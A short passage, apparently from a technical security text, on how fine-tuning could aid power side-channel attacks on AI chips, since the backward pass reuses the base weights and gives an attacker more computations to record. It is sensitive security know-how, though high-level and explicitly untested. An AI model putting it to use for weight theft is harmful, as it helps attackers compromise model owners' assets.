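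Tuning may also help an attacker who measures power use. In the backward pass, the chip multiplies gradients by the same base weights it used in the forward pass. This gives the attacker a second set of calculations to record, with different inputs. The attacker would have to know or estimate those gradients to predict the chip's power use, and nobody has tested whether that is feasible.
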